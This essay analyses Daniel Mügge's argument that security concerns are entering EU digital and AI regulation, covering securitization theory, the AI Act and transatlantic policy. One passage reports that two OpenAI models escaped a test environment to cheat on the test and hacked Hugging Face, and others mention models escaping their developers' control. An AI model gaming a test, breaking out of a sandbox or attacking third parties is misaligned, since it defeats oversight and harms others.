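# Daniel Mügge on the securitization of EU digital and AI regulation

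## Background: Mügge, securitization and the EU's draft AI rules

Daniel Mügge is a political economist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how the European Union governs artificial intelligence. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argued that security concerns were entering EU rules that had until then served mostly commercial aims. His case was the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Securitization, a term from the study of international relations, is roughly the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Mügge described an undecided struggle over how far the security view of AI should reach, and he found many of the worries behind it plausible.

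### From financial markets to AI

Mügge studied finance and economic statistics before turning to AI. His dissertation on European financial markets won the Jean Blondel prize for the best political science dissertation in Europe in 2009, and he later edited a book on Europe's role in global financial regulation after the 2007 crisis. In 2016 the University of Amsterdam (2016) named him Professor of Political Arithmetic. The title revives William Petty's seventeenth-century term for the use of statistics in government. Petty had surveyed Ireland and its people in the 1650s to help England rule them more effectively.

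Mügge studied the modern successors to Petty's figures, such as gross domestic product, inflation and the unemployment rate. From 2015 to 2021 he ran FickleFormulas, a project on the politics behind these numbers. The EU contributed just under €1.5 million, according to CORDIS, its database of research projects. Mügge told the University of Amsterdam (2021) that nobody can produce an unemployment rate without first choosing what to count. He and a colleague, Juliette Alenda-Demoutiez, traced how South Africans who had given up looking for work dropped out of their country's unemployment rate. On his University of Amsterdam profile he calls evidence-based policy "political arithmetic in self-denial", because officials present it as objective when it rests on political choices. His later work on security starts from the similar idea that people also decide, and fight over, whether a technology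 is a security matter.

Mügge's move to AI came with a Vici grant, which the Dutch Research Council awarded him in 2022. According to ACES, the university's centre for European studies, the grant was worth €1.5 million and the project was titled "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Global Interdependence". Mügge leads the team under the shorter name RegulAite. The project centres on regulatory interdependence, the effects that one jurisdiction's rules have inside another. In an interview for AIhub's *Researching EU regulation around AI* (2022), he gave the example of a promising Chinese system that detects cancer early. A European hospital would want to know whether the developers had collected their data ethically, but that collection took place under Chinese rules.

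In the same interview, Mügge said he wanted rules on AI because of concerns about privacy and autonomy, discrimination, and unwanted military applications, so he did not oppose regulating AI with security in mind. He also said the EU's approach should depend on the application. It might do best to follow the Americans on some, seek a global agreement on others, and go its own way on still others.

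### What securitization means

The idea of securitization goes back to a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, above all Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. During the 1980s, many of their colleagues had tried to widen the study of security beyond the military defence of the state to include the environment, welfare or migration. In 1995 Wæver raised two objections in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. First, if every human need is a security need, the word "security" no longer distinguishes anything. Second, because of the word's history, calling pollution a security problem encourages people to think of threats and defences and gives the state a leading part in the response, which Wæver doubted was always helpful.

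Wæver proposed studying what people do when they use the word "security". He treated it as a speech act, an utterance that changes something in the world instead of describing it, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The model for this is war, in which a threat to a state's survival takes priority because a state that loses its independence can no longer settle any other question for itself. Wæver also saw that those in power may be tempted to use the label simply to gain control of an issue.

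Three years later Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, built the idea into a general framework for military, political, economic, societal and environmental affairs. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes how it works. A securitizing actor, usually a government or someone else with authority, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive faces an existential threat. The threatened thing, called the referent object, may be a state, an industry, a nation's identity or the climate. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it, and that acceptance justifies emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. Terrorism is the standard example. Since September 2001 governments have used the terrorist threat to justify mass surveillance, limits on civil rights and war, while societies tolerate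 traffic, which kills far more people each year.

This scheme is hard to apply. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, reviewed two decades of research and found the audience to be one of its least developed parts. There may be several audiences, and they may disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament. It is also unclear how a researcher could tell that an audience has accepted the threat. A change of policy might be the sign, but policies can change a little or a lot. Some later scholars have also dropped the sharp distinction between normal and exceptional politics, on which the original definition depends.

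Mügge cites several of these critics and acknowledges that he uses the term "securitization" loosely. He defines it as the degree to which people understand something, and potentially govern it, as relevant to security. They may see it as a weakness, a threat or a tool that makes them safer. In each case, they put the security view ahead of others, such as those based on individual rights or economic gain.

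Mügge drops much of the original theory. He does not require an existential threat or a decisive utterance, and he does not ask whether an audience has agreed or whether emergency measures have followed. He also uses "referent object" differently. In the Copenhagen scheme it means the thing in danger, while Mügge uses it for whatever people look at through a security lens, such as a payment network or a face-recognition system. He keeps the claim that nothing is a security matter by nature, so people's view of a technology can change while the technology stays the same.

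The looser definition suits his subject. A law that the EU's institutions draft, amend and argue over for several years is normal politics, and would hardly count as securitization under the 1998 definition. But Mügge's version loses the earlier definition's threshold. He offers no scale for his "degree", so two readers could disagree about how much securitization the same exemption for the police amounts to, and could not use his definition to settle it.

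Mügge's definition is also more neutral about securitization. A rule can become more securitized for good reasons or bad ones, and one has to look at the case to tell which. Wæver and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics, though some of their critics replied that the climate crisis, for example, is grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

### Regulation as a way of providing security

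The other half of Mügge's vocabulary comes from research on the EU as a maker of rules. In *From the Positive to the Regulatory State*, Giandomenico Majone (1997) observed that since the late 1970s, international competition and European integration had pushed European governments to tax and spend less and make more rules. He called the older, interventionist state "positive", meaning that it does things itself, with its own money and staff, whereas a regulatory state tells others what they must do.

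The EU is the extreme case of a regulatory state. Its budget, as Majone (1998) pointed out, is too small for large programmes of redistribution or economic stabilisation, and regulation is by far its most important type of policy. Rules cost regulators little because the firms that have to comply bear most of the expense. The EU also has no army, and its member states have been slow to hand over military means or tax revenue, so regulation is usually the best instrument its officials have when they want to change something.

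JEPP Online's *Special Issue* (2023) disputes the conventional view that security belongs to sovereign states with their own means of coercion. Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss, political scientists at LMU Munich, edited the issue for the *Journal of European Public Policy*, and Mügge wrote his article for it. Kruck and Weiss distinguish a positive security state, which provides security with its own forces, money and equipment, from a regulatory security state, which provides it by setting rules for private companies.

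A government can withhold a military technology from an adversary if its own laboratories developed it, but if a private firm did, the government has to write export rules or put conditions into the firm's contract. A good deal of the European response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also involved acting through private companies. Governments sent weapons from their stocks, but they also pressed private arms makers to open new production lines, and the EU had several Russian banks cut off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, which is a private company under Belgian law.

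Kruck and Weiss add a second difference, which is why people accept a decision. A positive security state relies on political authority, meaning that its leaders may decide because they hold office by recognised procedures, such as elections. A regulatory security state relies on expertise, and people follow its rules because they believe that the rule-makers know the subject. Kruck and Weiss treat both states as ideal types which real governments mix. France's cybersecurity agency, for example, sets rules for private operators of vital networks but answers directly to the prime minister, while many other European countries leave such decisions largely to technical experts. Kruck and Weiss do not recommend the regulatory state, because in their assessment it gives experts and companies more influence at the expense of elected politicians, and its record in making people safer is uneven.

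Other contributors to the same issue doubted that the regulatory security state can stand alone. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2023), in *The security state in Europe*, held that rules and expertise still depend on power and political authority, which only the positive state supplies. They also attributed the growth of the regulatory security state to the particular historical conditions of the past three decades. Their objection is serious, because a regulator that cannot punish companies will struggle to make them obey. Mügge did not think the regulatory state was replacing the positive state either. He thought the war in Ukraine was making both grow. He disagreed with Kruck and Weiss, who had described regulation moving into security, because he saw security moving into regulation as well.

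### The AI Act when Mügge wrote

The journal received Mügge's manuscript on 1 July 2022, accepted it on 7 September and put it online on 30 January 2023. RegulAite only began work in September 2022, so the article comes at the start of that research and does not report its results. Russia had invaded Ukraine a little over four months before Mügge submitted the text. He saw that the war had revived older ideas of statecraft, but he left open whether politicians would now gain ground against private experts in the governance of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the journal had accepted the article, so the article does not discuss the public argument about AI that followed.

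The AI Act was then a proposal. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had published it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments were debating it. It was written as a law about products and markets. The Commission wanted a single set of rules so that a company could sell an AI system across the EU without satisfying a different law in each country. It also wanted these systems to be safe and to respect fundamental rights such as privacy and protection from discrimination. The proposal drew its method largely from EU product safety law and set stricter duties for riskier systems. It would ban a few uses. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, would have to test and document them before sale, and most other systems would face few new duties or none.

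The Commission's draft was broad enough to cover algorithms without a clear machine-learning component. The Commission deliberately left out military AI, a field in which it has few powers, but it could not avoid police use so easily. The draft would have banned most remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, but it made exceptions for several kinds of law enforcement. Those exceptions dismayed privacy advocates and members of the European Parliament.

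## How security concerns enter technology regulation, according to Mügge

Kruck and Weiss argued that the regulatory security state arose because governments depend on private companies, which own much of the technology that security requires and understand it better than officials do. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, Mügge accepted this explanation but thought it covered only half of the process. He called the rise of the regulatory security state a "two-way road" because security concerns were also entering existing rules.

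The two directions affect power differently. A police force that buys its analysis software from a company gives up some control to that company. When officials add security conditions to a law about selling products, they bring a traditional state concern into a field that commercial motives had dominated. Security can then override the aims that previously guided the rules. Mügge mentions competitiveness, product safety, the environment and individual rights such as privacy, but does not single out consumer protection.

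Mügge does not claim that security is new to technology policy. American and Soviet defence departments paid for much of the early development of computing, and governments have long restricted the export of sensitive technology. He concedes that the United States and China may have used economic rules for strategic ends all along, and that the change therefore looks newer from Europe than from elsewhere.

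### From drones to power grids

Mügge places technologies on a spectrum according to how they come to matter for security. At one end are devices designed for security, such as reconnaissance drones. Governments regulate these devices to encourage their development, control their use and keep them from rivals. Most of the discussion started by Kruck and Weiss concerned such devices.

Civilian technologies that governments also use for security fall in the middle. Airlines collect passenger data to run their business, and governments search the same data for suspects, so security need not be the only or even the main purpose of the system. Civilian systems that matter for security because they are vulnerable fall at the far end. An attacker could shut down an energy grid, for example, so governments require private operators to protect their computers, even though nobody uses the grid as a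 security device.

Mügge counts the airline data and the grid as cases of securitization because people had to start seeing them as security matters, whereas a military drone was one from the beginning. This distinction shows how a technology becomes relevant to security, but not how much anyone loses as a result. A duty to guard the grid against hackers costs the operator and its customers some money but otherwise serves their interests, since they all want the electricity to stay on. Passengers whose records go to the police give up some privacy. Mügge's main worry, that security will displace other aims, therefore applies much more to the passengers than to the grid.

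The type of technology also does not determine how governments will respond. In *Supranational security states for national security problems*, Sivan-Sevilla (2023) compared EU policy on dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military or policing uses), network security and borders. He found a different type of security state in each field, and traced the differences to earlier institutional choices and the crises each field had gone through.

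Technologies can also move between commerce and security. Airline records moved towards security, and some military AI may move the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes several projects with possible civilian uses that the EU pays for through its defence fund, including FaRADAI, which received €18 million. One interviewee warned that developers could build such systems in secret and later bring them into everyday life without ever having met EU legal standards of openness and accountability for civilian products.

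### Why digital technology, and AI in particular

Mügge gives two reasons why digital technology is so open to securitization. First, it is everywhere. Payments, navigation, communications, logistics and power generation all depend on it, and an attacker can disrupt them from another continent. Second, code is hard to contain. A government can keep an advanced missile from an adversary by guarding materials and factories, but anyone who has harmful software can send it around the world in seconds. Mügge calls this a difference of degree, since software still needs hardware and people who can operate it.

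His second reason applies to some AI better than to the rest. Training the most capable models takes large data centres with specialised chips, and a government can find the data centres and restrict chip exports. But a thief needs only a copy of the file and far less hardware to run a trained model.

AI adds three further difficulties. First, it is a dual-use technology, because a shop or an army can use the same ability to identify objects or monitor large amounts of data. Second, it is a general-purpose technology that people use across most of the economy and society, as they do electricity. Mügge points out that AI improves things that already exist, including fighter jets, hacking and surveillance, rather than working on its own like a separate set of weapons, so it is difficult to say where the security-relevant part begins. Third, nobody knows what its future uses will be.

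Mügge illustrates the last two points by comparing AI with nuclear power, which also has civilian and military uses. Nuclear power's two main applications, energy and weapons, have stayed the same for decades. AI has so many applications that governments cannot easily sort them into desirable and undesirable ones, and more will come.

This overstates how easily civilian and military uses of nuclear technology can be separated. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why international inspectors visit civilian plants. But inspectors can weigh and count physical material, and software contains nothing similar to measure. The contrast between nuclear technology and AI may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of containing code as to AI's many uses.

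### What officials do not know

Mügge writes that with most technologies, governments can eventually learn what companies know, even if they start late. AI changes so fast that understanding earlier systems is not enough to judge current ones, so he calls the developers' advantage permanent. Officials may also lack the more basic knowledge of what AI could do, so they cannot tell how much expertise they need or whether a company is offering the right kind. With satellite navigation, by contrast, they knew what they wanted and had to find out how to build it.

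Companies can exploit this by selling governments unnecessary tools or pressing for rules that serve only the companies' interests. Economists call the second practice regulatory capture. Mügge expects more room for capture when officials are more uncertain, as long as companies can tell a plausible story about security.

He offers little direct evidence of this. Following another contributor to the special issue, he writes that the Global Tech Panel, which advised the EU on technology and foreign policy, "heavily involves the American armaments industry". *Global Tech Panel*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists 14 members, including Microsoft's president, a Google vice-president, a Spotify executive, the chairman of Siemens, the head of an Oxford college and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for her work on bias in facial analysis. None of the 14 represents a traditional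 arms maker. Mügge's description is accurate only if Microsoft and Google count as part of the arms industry. That is not absurd, because both have contributed to American military AI, but it is a looser claim than his words suggest. The list does support his broader point that technology companies were prominent in advising the EU on these questions, including the rules for autonomous weapons.

The idea that companies push superfluous rules has less support. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025), campaigners complained that parts of industry wanted to "stop the clock" on the AI Act because the technical standards were not ready. They said industry itself was mainly responsible for the delay, and cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, on how large technology companies had weakened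 the rules for advanced AI. If the campaigners are right, this is capture too, but the companies used their influence to get fewer and later rules. Mügge gives no example of a needless security rule that a company persuaded the EU to adopt.

The EU has since tried to close the knowledge gap, which makes it easier to judge whether the gap is permanent. The European Commission now has an AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. In June 2026, after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the office had the technical capacity for the job. The Commission replied that the office employed more than 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The same month, the Commission announced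 a panel of 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members are academics, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and their tasks include warning the office about systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control.

The office has also gained legal powers that partly make up for what its staff do not know, because it can now require companies to provide information. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and request access to them, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for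 information*.

But the office is small for this work. Stan put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer and cites a recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The office has struggled to recruit, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares its budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million Britain initially gave its own AI institute. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025. Mügge had accepted that governments might close the gap if they built expertise to match the companies'. The EU has started to build it but is still far from matching them.

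The United States has tried harder and for longer. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, studied the American government's dealings with the makers of autonomous weapons from the 1990s to the early 2020s. They argue that a government must choose between letting expert companies work freely, which brings better technology, and controlling them closely, which makes them less useful. In the later 2010s the Pentagon tried to build up its own capacity by creating a joint centre for AI and giving its internal laboratories more money, but it could not compete with private employers for talent and failed to replace the companies' expertise.

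This supports Mügge's view that dependence on private knowledge lasts. But a government can still regulate the companies it depends on. After its in-house effort failed, the American government turned to strict, binding rules for the companies it still relied on. Johansen and Kruck attribute this to fast technical progress, which made the companies indispensable, and simultaneous rivalry with China, which made the government unwilling to leave them alone.

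### When in doubt, securitize

Mügge combines these steps into what he calls an "in case of doubt, securitize" logic. Officials face a technology with many uses, some of them military, and cannot tell which will turn out to be dangerous. The companies that could advise them have products to sell. The cautious choice is to treat doubtful cases as security matters, so the security label spreads to many technologies that no army would ever have developed or owned.

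However, officials in doubt can also do the opposite, and Mügge does not show any official reasoning in the way he describes. After Russia invaded Ukraine, *Is Europe's Tech Regulation a Gift to Russia?*, a commentary from the American think tank CEPA, criticised EU policymakers for ignoring security. It discussed two other laws of the same period, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which set rules for large online platforms. It argued that policymakers had dismissed serious warnings as exaggerations or as excuses for big technology companies, and that public bodies would struggle to match the protection offered by Google, Apple or Facebook. Mügge distrusts this kind of appeal to private expertise, and in this case it apparently did not persuade EU policymakers.

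### Objections to the concept and the method

Mügge's claim that people disagree about how far security should reach is almost impossible to refute, because he treats securitization as a matter of degree and calls the struggle over it undecided. A claim should be refutable even if the definition it uses cannot be false. A final AI Act that gave security a large place would have fitted his account. If the Act had given security a small place, he could have answered that the security view had lost this round.

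He also makes the bolder claim that security is gaining weight in EU technology rules. This claim could be wrong, and a researcher could test it by comparing successive drafts of a law to see whether the exceptions for security grew or shrank, and by checking what reasons the negotiators gave. Mügge does not set out such a test, but Johansen and Kruck did for their own theory. They stated which form of government control they expected under each combination of technical change and rivalry between states, chose measures such as patents, computing power and military spending, and said they would consider the theory falsified if the pattern did not appear.

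Genschel and Jachtenfuchs made a related criticism in *The security state in Europe*, pointing out that the regulatory security state looks more important the more widely one defines security. They were answering Kruck and Weiss, but the point applies more strongly to Mügge, whose definition extends from weapons to any civilian system that someone could attack. A researcher who defines security that widely will find it in a great deal of ordinary regulation.

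Mügge's choice of AI as a case also makes it hard to generalise from his findings. He describes AI both as an "exemplary case" and as an "extreme case", but an extreme case can only show that something is possible and make it easier to see how it works, not show how common it is. He also attributes the securitization of AI to features that he thinks other technologies have to a lesser degree. If officials securitize AI because its uses are so many and so uncertain, we should expect less securitization in the rules for payment systems, where the uses are well known. Johansen and Kruck also studied a single country, but they chose it as a typical case and acknowledged that this limited how far their findings applied.

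Later research partly supports Mügge. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) covers four other EU policies, on computer chips, foreign subsidies, critical raw materials and joint industrial projects. In each, the Commission used security arguments to extend its role, and it won over businesses by presenting intervention as a way to protect the single market. The study also found that the law had changed less than the language, and that tight budgets and divisions between member states held the EU back. Because these policies mostly build up or protect industry, they show that the trend extends beyond AI, but not that it has reached product rules in general. Chander and Gürses (2024), in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, make a much broader claim than Mügge, that the EU's digital agenda as a whole is committed to securitization. The complaint about the two platform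 laws counts against that claim.

### Whether the threats are real

Mügge holds that people decide what counts as a security matter, but he does not think the dangers are invented. He writes that repeated cyberattacks have shown that it is plausible to treat digital infrastructure as a security concern. In his view, people still have to decide how serious an attack was, which technologies it concerns, and what they would give up to prevent the next one.

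The case for worrying about AI has become much stronger since Mügge wrote, and officials no longer have to rely on a company's sales pitch to believe that AI can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. To cheat on the test, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was citing the summer's incidents as a reason to seek an international agreement.

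The incident is a good reason to test models before release and give regulators access to them. These measures resemble ordinary product safety rules and do not reduce privacy or other individual rights. The incident gives little support for wider police surveillance, which would not have stopped the attack. Because a real threat can justify some security rules but not others, each rule needs evidence that it reduces the danger and that the benefit is worth what people lose.

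## Alliance with the United States or a separate European course

If AI is a security matter, the EU also has to decide which countries to write its rules with. When Mügge wrote, the two main options were to ally with the United States against China or to pursue a "third way", governing AI differently from both.

### The case for an alliance

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, published its final report in 2021. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge cites the report as an example of an American debate that treats AI mainly as a contest with China. As he summarises that debate, Europe is "deluded" to seek a third way and should join an American-led alliance of "like-minded countries" to contain China's technological rise.

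Supporters of an alliance with the United States set out their case in *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, a 2023 publication by the think tank CEPA. In the foreword, CEPA's president, Alina Polyakova, wrote that Washington always considers security when discussing new regulations and that the EU almost never does. She found this understandable, because the EU leaves defence to NATO and the member states, but dangerous while Russia was at war in Ukraine and China threatened the West's technological lead. Lauren Naniche wrote the chapter on AI with Ylli Bajraktari, former executive director of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They warned that China would win if the United States and the EU did not work together. They also expected the EU's detailed rules to be hard to enforce, become outdated quickly and divide the allies.

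Other contributors drew on cases outside AI. When Russian cruise missiles hit the Ukrainian government's data centre, the data survived because Microsoft, VMware and other Western companies had moved it out of the country. CEPA concluded that a government that insists on keeping its data at home, or on avoiding American suppliers, may be less safe. CEPA also complained that the Digital Markets Act would oblige Google to share search data with rivals and had no exemption to keep out Russian or Chinese firms.

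The alliance argument is most persuasive on export controls, because no country controls the whole supply chain for chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. When the United States restricted China's chip industry in October 2022, it therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar restrictions, and both governments agreed the following January. Older forums are poorly suited to such agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, needs consensus among its 42 members, including Russia. In CEPA's chapter on the subject, Matthew Eitel wanted democracies to work towards a new arrangement.

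Eitel also warned the United States against coercing its allies. After Washington restricted satellite exports in the late 1990s, American companies' share of the industry's revenue fell from over 60% to 41% by 2005, and China and other countries found different suppliers.

The chip controls are a good reason for Europe to coordinate exports with the United States, but a weak reason to adopt a common AI law. The Netherlands agreed to restrict ASML's sales while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so a European government can join an American export policy while keeping separate rules for products sold in the EU.

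### The case for a third way

The EU calls its approach to AI "human-centric". Mügge explains the term by contrasting the EU with the United States, which leaves companies largely free, and China, where the government uses AI to watch and control the population.

Supporters of this course regard strict rules as a source of power as well as a protection for citizens. Companies must follow EU rules to sell there, and some then apply them elsewhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the EU's firmness as a geopolitical strategy. It warned that Europe could lose its influence over global standards by loosening its rules, without becoming any more independent, because the real obstacles to European AI were underfunding, a divided market and reliance on foreign infrastructure. After Trump's re-election, EU Cyber Direct's *Europe’s Wake-Up Call for Tech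 Leadership* added that Europe's digital future should not depend on an American election every four years.

The EU could pursue a third way without isolating itself. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, proposes that the EU combine the AI Act with competition law and the Digital Markets Act to both supervise AI and spread private power more widely. CERRE expects this to make the EU a more credible partner for like-minded countries.

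Mügge has given a less flattering explanation of the EU's strictness. In the University of Amsterdam's *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), he said that it is easier to be tough on foreign companies, and that American or Chinese companies make most of the essential digital tools. He also mentioned European caution about rapid change driven by very rich people, and a greater willingness to limit online speech. If the companies' nationality matters as much as he suggests, the third way could become harder to defend once Europe has large AI companies of its own, because they would lobby against strict rules.

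### How a security view changes cooperation

The choice matters because of regulatory interdependence. In *Regulatory interdependence in AI*, Mügge (2024) argued that most governments end up as "rule takers". They have the legal right to regulate AI within their borders, but the actions of the United States, China or the EU largely determine how much they can achieve.

Governments have usually judged each other's rules by their effects on trade. Common rules let a company sell the same product in many countries, while incompatible rules keep it out of foreign markets. Lax rules can give domestic producers an advantage and tempt other governments to relax theirs. Two governments can still agree on a common rule when both countries benefit, even if one benefits more.

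Under a security view, governments care more about relative gains, or whether a rival gains more than they do. Suppose that a shared technical standard would earn European companies €5 billion and Chinese companies €8 billion. A trade official would accept it because both sides gain, but a security official might refuse because China would gain more and could spend the difference on its army. Mügge expects governments that reason like this to share technology and knowledge less, which slows innovation, and to cooperate mainly with existing allies. They are even more cautious because they cannot know what a rival will eventually do with the knowledge.

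Mügge's example is finance, in particular the SWIFT payments network. Banks joined SWIFT to make payments easier, and from a trade perspective it becomes more useful with every bank that joins. But once banks everywhere depend on it, exclusion does great damage. Governments later saw that they could use this dependence as a weapon, and they have used the threat of exclusion against Iran and Russia. They have also enlisted banks to look for terrorists' money.

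SWIFT is a Belgian company, but the EU does not fully control its use as a weapon. In 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions, although the EU was trying to preserve trade with Iran.

The example fits AI infrastructure better than AI rules. A government can cut another country off from a payment network, a cloud service or a supply of chips, but not from a rule about how to test software. Mügge discusses both infrastructure and rules under regulatory interdependence, although they call for different remedies. Governments can deal with conflicting rules by negotiating common ones, but to protect itself from a cut-off, a country also needs other suppliers.

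### Who gains and loses power

Mügge expects securitization to strengthen the European Commission relative to the member states. The Commission has few powers over defence but many over trade and products, and those powers become relevant to security once AI becomes a security issue.

The EU as a whole may lose influence, however. Much of its power abroad comes from the size of its market, which counts for less when governments compare military strength. Russia hardly matters as a buyer or seller of digital technology, but its ability to carry out cyberattacks made it a serious consideration even before the war in Ukraine. NATO would also gain more say over questions that the Commission used to settle mostly by itself.

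The EU would also lose a bargaining tool. It can normally offer a country easier access to its market in return for a concession on something unrelated, such as fishing or farm goods. If security rules determine who may sell AI in Europe, the Commission can no longer make that offer freely.

According to Mügge, a full alliance would join Europe and the United States in one regulatory space and "smother" any attempt at European rules that differed much from American ones. It would also work against worldwide agreements that let knowledge and technology flow to everyone. The EU already takes part in many such arrangements, including international technical standards, and leaving them would harm it politically and economically.

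But Mügge also points out that security fears, for example of an arms race, can make governments keener on multilateral agreement. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, reasons this way in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026). It observes that states increasingly use technological dependence as a weapon, and concludes that the world needs a new multilateral digital order built on United Nations agreements.

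Mügge does not say when fear will produce broad agreements and when it will produce rival blocs. That may depend on the kind of danger. When Henna Virkkunen called for an international agreement in 2026, she was responding to AI models that had escaped their developers' control, which could hurt any country. Rivals have much more reason to cooperate against such accidents than to share technology that could help one of them defeat the other.

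### After Trump's return

The main forum for transatlantic cooperation was the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States launched in September 2021 to coordinate technology policy, including on AI. It was struggling well before Trump returned to office. Its agenda was very broad, it missed its more ambitious goals, and the EU hesitated to use it against China. CEPA complained that EU officials treated their domestic rules as non-negotiable and never consulted the council about the Data Act, a law on data sharing. After Trump's election, Euronews (2024) reported that experts thought the council's future was uncertain. Cooperation in the council ended under his new administration.

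In *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (2025), Mügge and Leevi Saari, a doctoral candidate at his university, described how American hostility had convinced many people in Brussels that dependence on American technology was a real vulnerability. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had attacked "onerous international rules" while Trump was threatening tariffs. The two asked what would happen if Trump stopped security updates for European Windows computers until Brussels followed his lead. They wrote that digital dependence at least held "the potential for extortion", and that building European capacity was therefore crucial.

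Mügge and Saari did not think the EU had a coherent answer. Advocates of competitiveness wanted fewer rules and deeper markets so that European companies could beat others on price or quality. Advocates of digital sovereignty wanted governments to build up European suppliers, for instance by favouring them in public purchasing. Institutional inertia held both back, because the member states had deliberately created an EU without a forceful executive. Mügge and Saari therefore hesitated to call the EU's looser approach to AI a surrender to Trump. It might also have been an attempt to draw European companies into a new industrial policy, or the result of disagreement.

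Later events support what they wrote about inertia. In March 2026 the Commission presented an Industrial Accelerator Act under the motto "Buy European". According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy*, little of that promise remained after months of delays and hard negotiations with the member states.

Their fear of American pressure also looks better founded than it did in 2025. Jahangir (2026) recounts in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. The order came within days of *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI researchers who had expected such a step in 2029. The order shows that Washington is able and willing to cut Europeans off from leading AI systems. For this to be extortion, Washington would also have to make a demand, such as weaker EU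 rules in return for access.

The case for an alliance has therefore lost ground. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, named three barriers to closer cooperation on AI: unpredictable American policy, European countries' positions on China, and Washington's reluctance to accommodate European interests. He saw better prospects for cooperation on older types of chips, where both sides want to stop Chinese producers from driving out their competitors.

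In 2023 Mügge expected that a successful securitization of AI would ally the EU with the United States on security grounds and undermine the third way. Since 2025, however, Europeans have also used security to argue for more distance from the United States. Security reasoning leads countries to cooperate with their allies only as long as they trust them.

### Mügge's support for European capacity

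Mügge's position has become less clear. In 2023 he warned that securitization replaces economic reasoning about cooperation with "a sceptical friend-or-foe mindset". In the 2025 interview with his university, he said that reliance on American and Chinese products made Europe vulnerable and that the EU must invest in its own technology industry. His example of the Windows updates comes close to securitizing technology as he defines the term.

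He does not flatly contradict himself. In the 2023 article he accepted that many security concerns were plausible, and he described their spread without asking Europe to ignore them. Paying for a European data centre also does not require treating foreigners as enemies. But a "buy European" rule does sort suppliers by nationality. Mügge and Saari mention such rules among the tools that advocates of sovereignty favour, without saying whether they themselves would adopt them.

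Mügge differs from many other advocates of European capacity in the purpose he wants it to serve. In the same interview, he put well-being ahead of uncontrolled technological development and pointed out that fast growth in the United States came with extreme inequality and shorter lives. In *AI & Innovation*, Mügge (2025) warned that pursuing every kind of AI innovation would waste resources on useless or harmful products. In his 2024 study of AI sovereignty, he also asks whether the EU wants to win a race or refuse to take part.

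In *The AI Matrix*, Mügge, Paul and Stan (2026) extend this criticism to the world economy, arguing that rivalry between the United States and China increasingly dominates AI and entrenches other countries' dependence on them. They treat grand stories about AI as "rhetorical ammunition" in fights over who benefits. University of Bergen's *New book unpacks the global politics of AI tech transformation* summarises their view that a few superpowers and very rich business elites drive the race with little regard for most people's well-being. In University of Amsterdam's *AI is about politics* (2026), Mügge said that societies can shape AI and, where appropriate, "simply say 'No'".

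Mügge wants Europe to have enough capacity to make its own choices, including the choice to reject some AI, and this is compatible with his dislike of an AI race. But he does not explain how to limit the argument from vulnerability. Officials who worry about dependence could apply his "in case of doubt, securitize" logic to almost any foreign chip or program, and European companies would have good reason to encourage them. Neither the 2025 interview nor the article with Saari provides a test for which dependencies are dangerous enough to justify the cost of replacing them.

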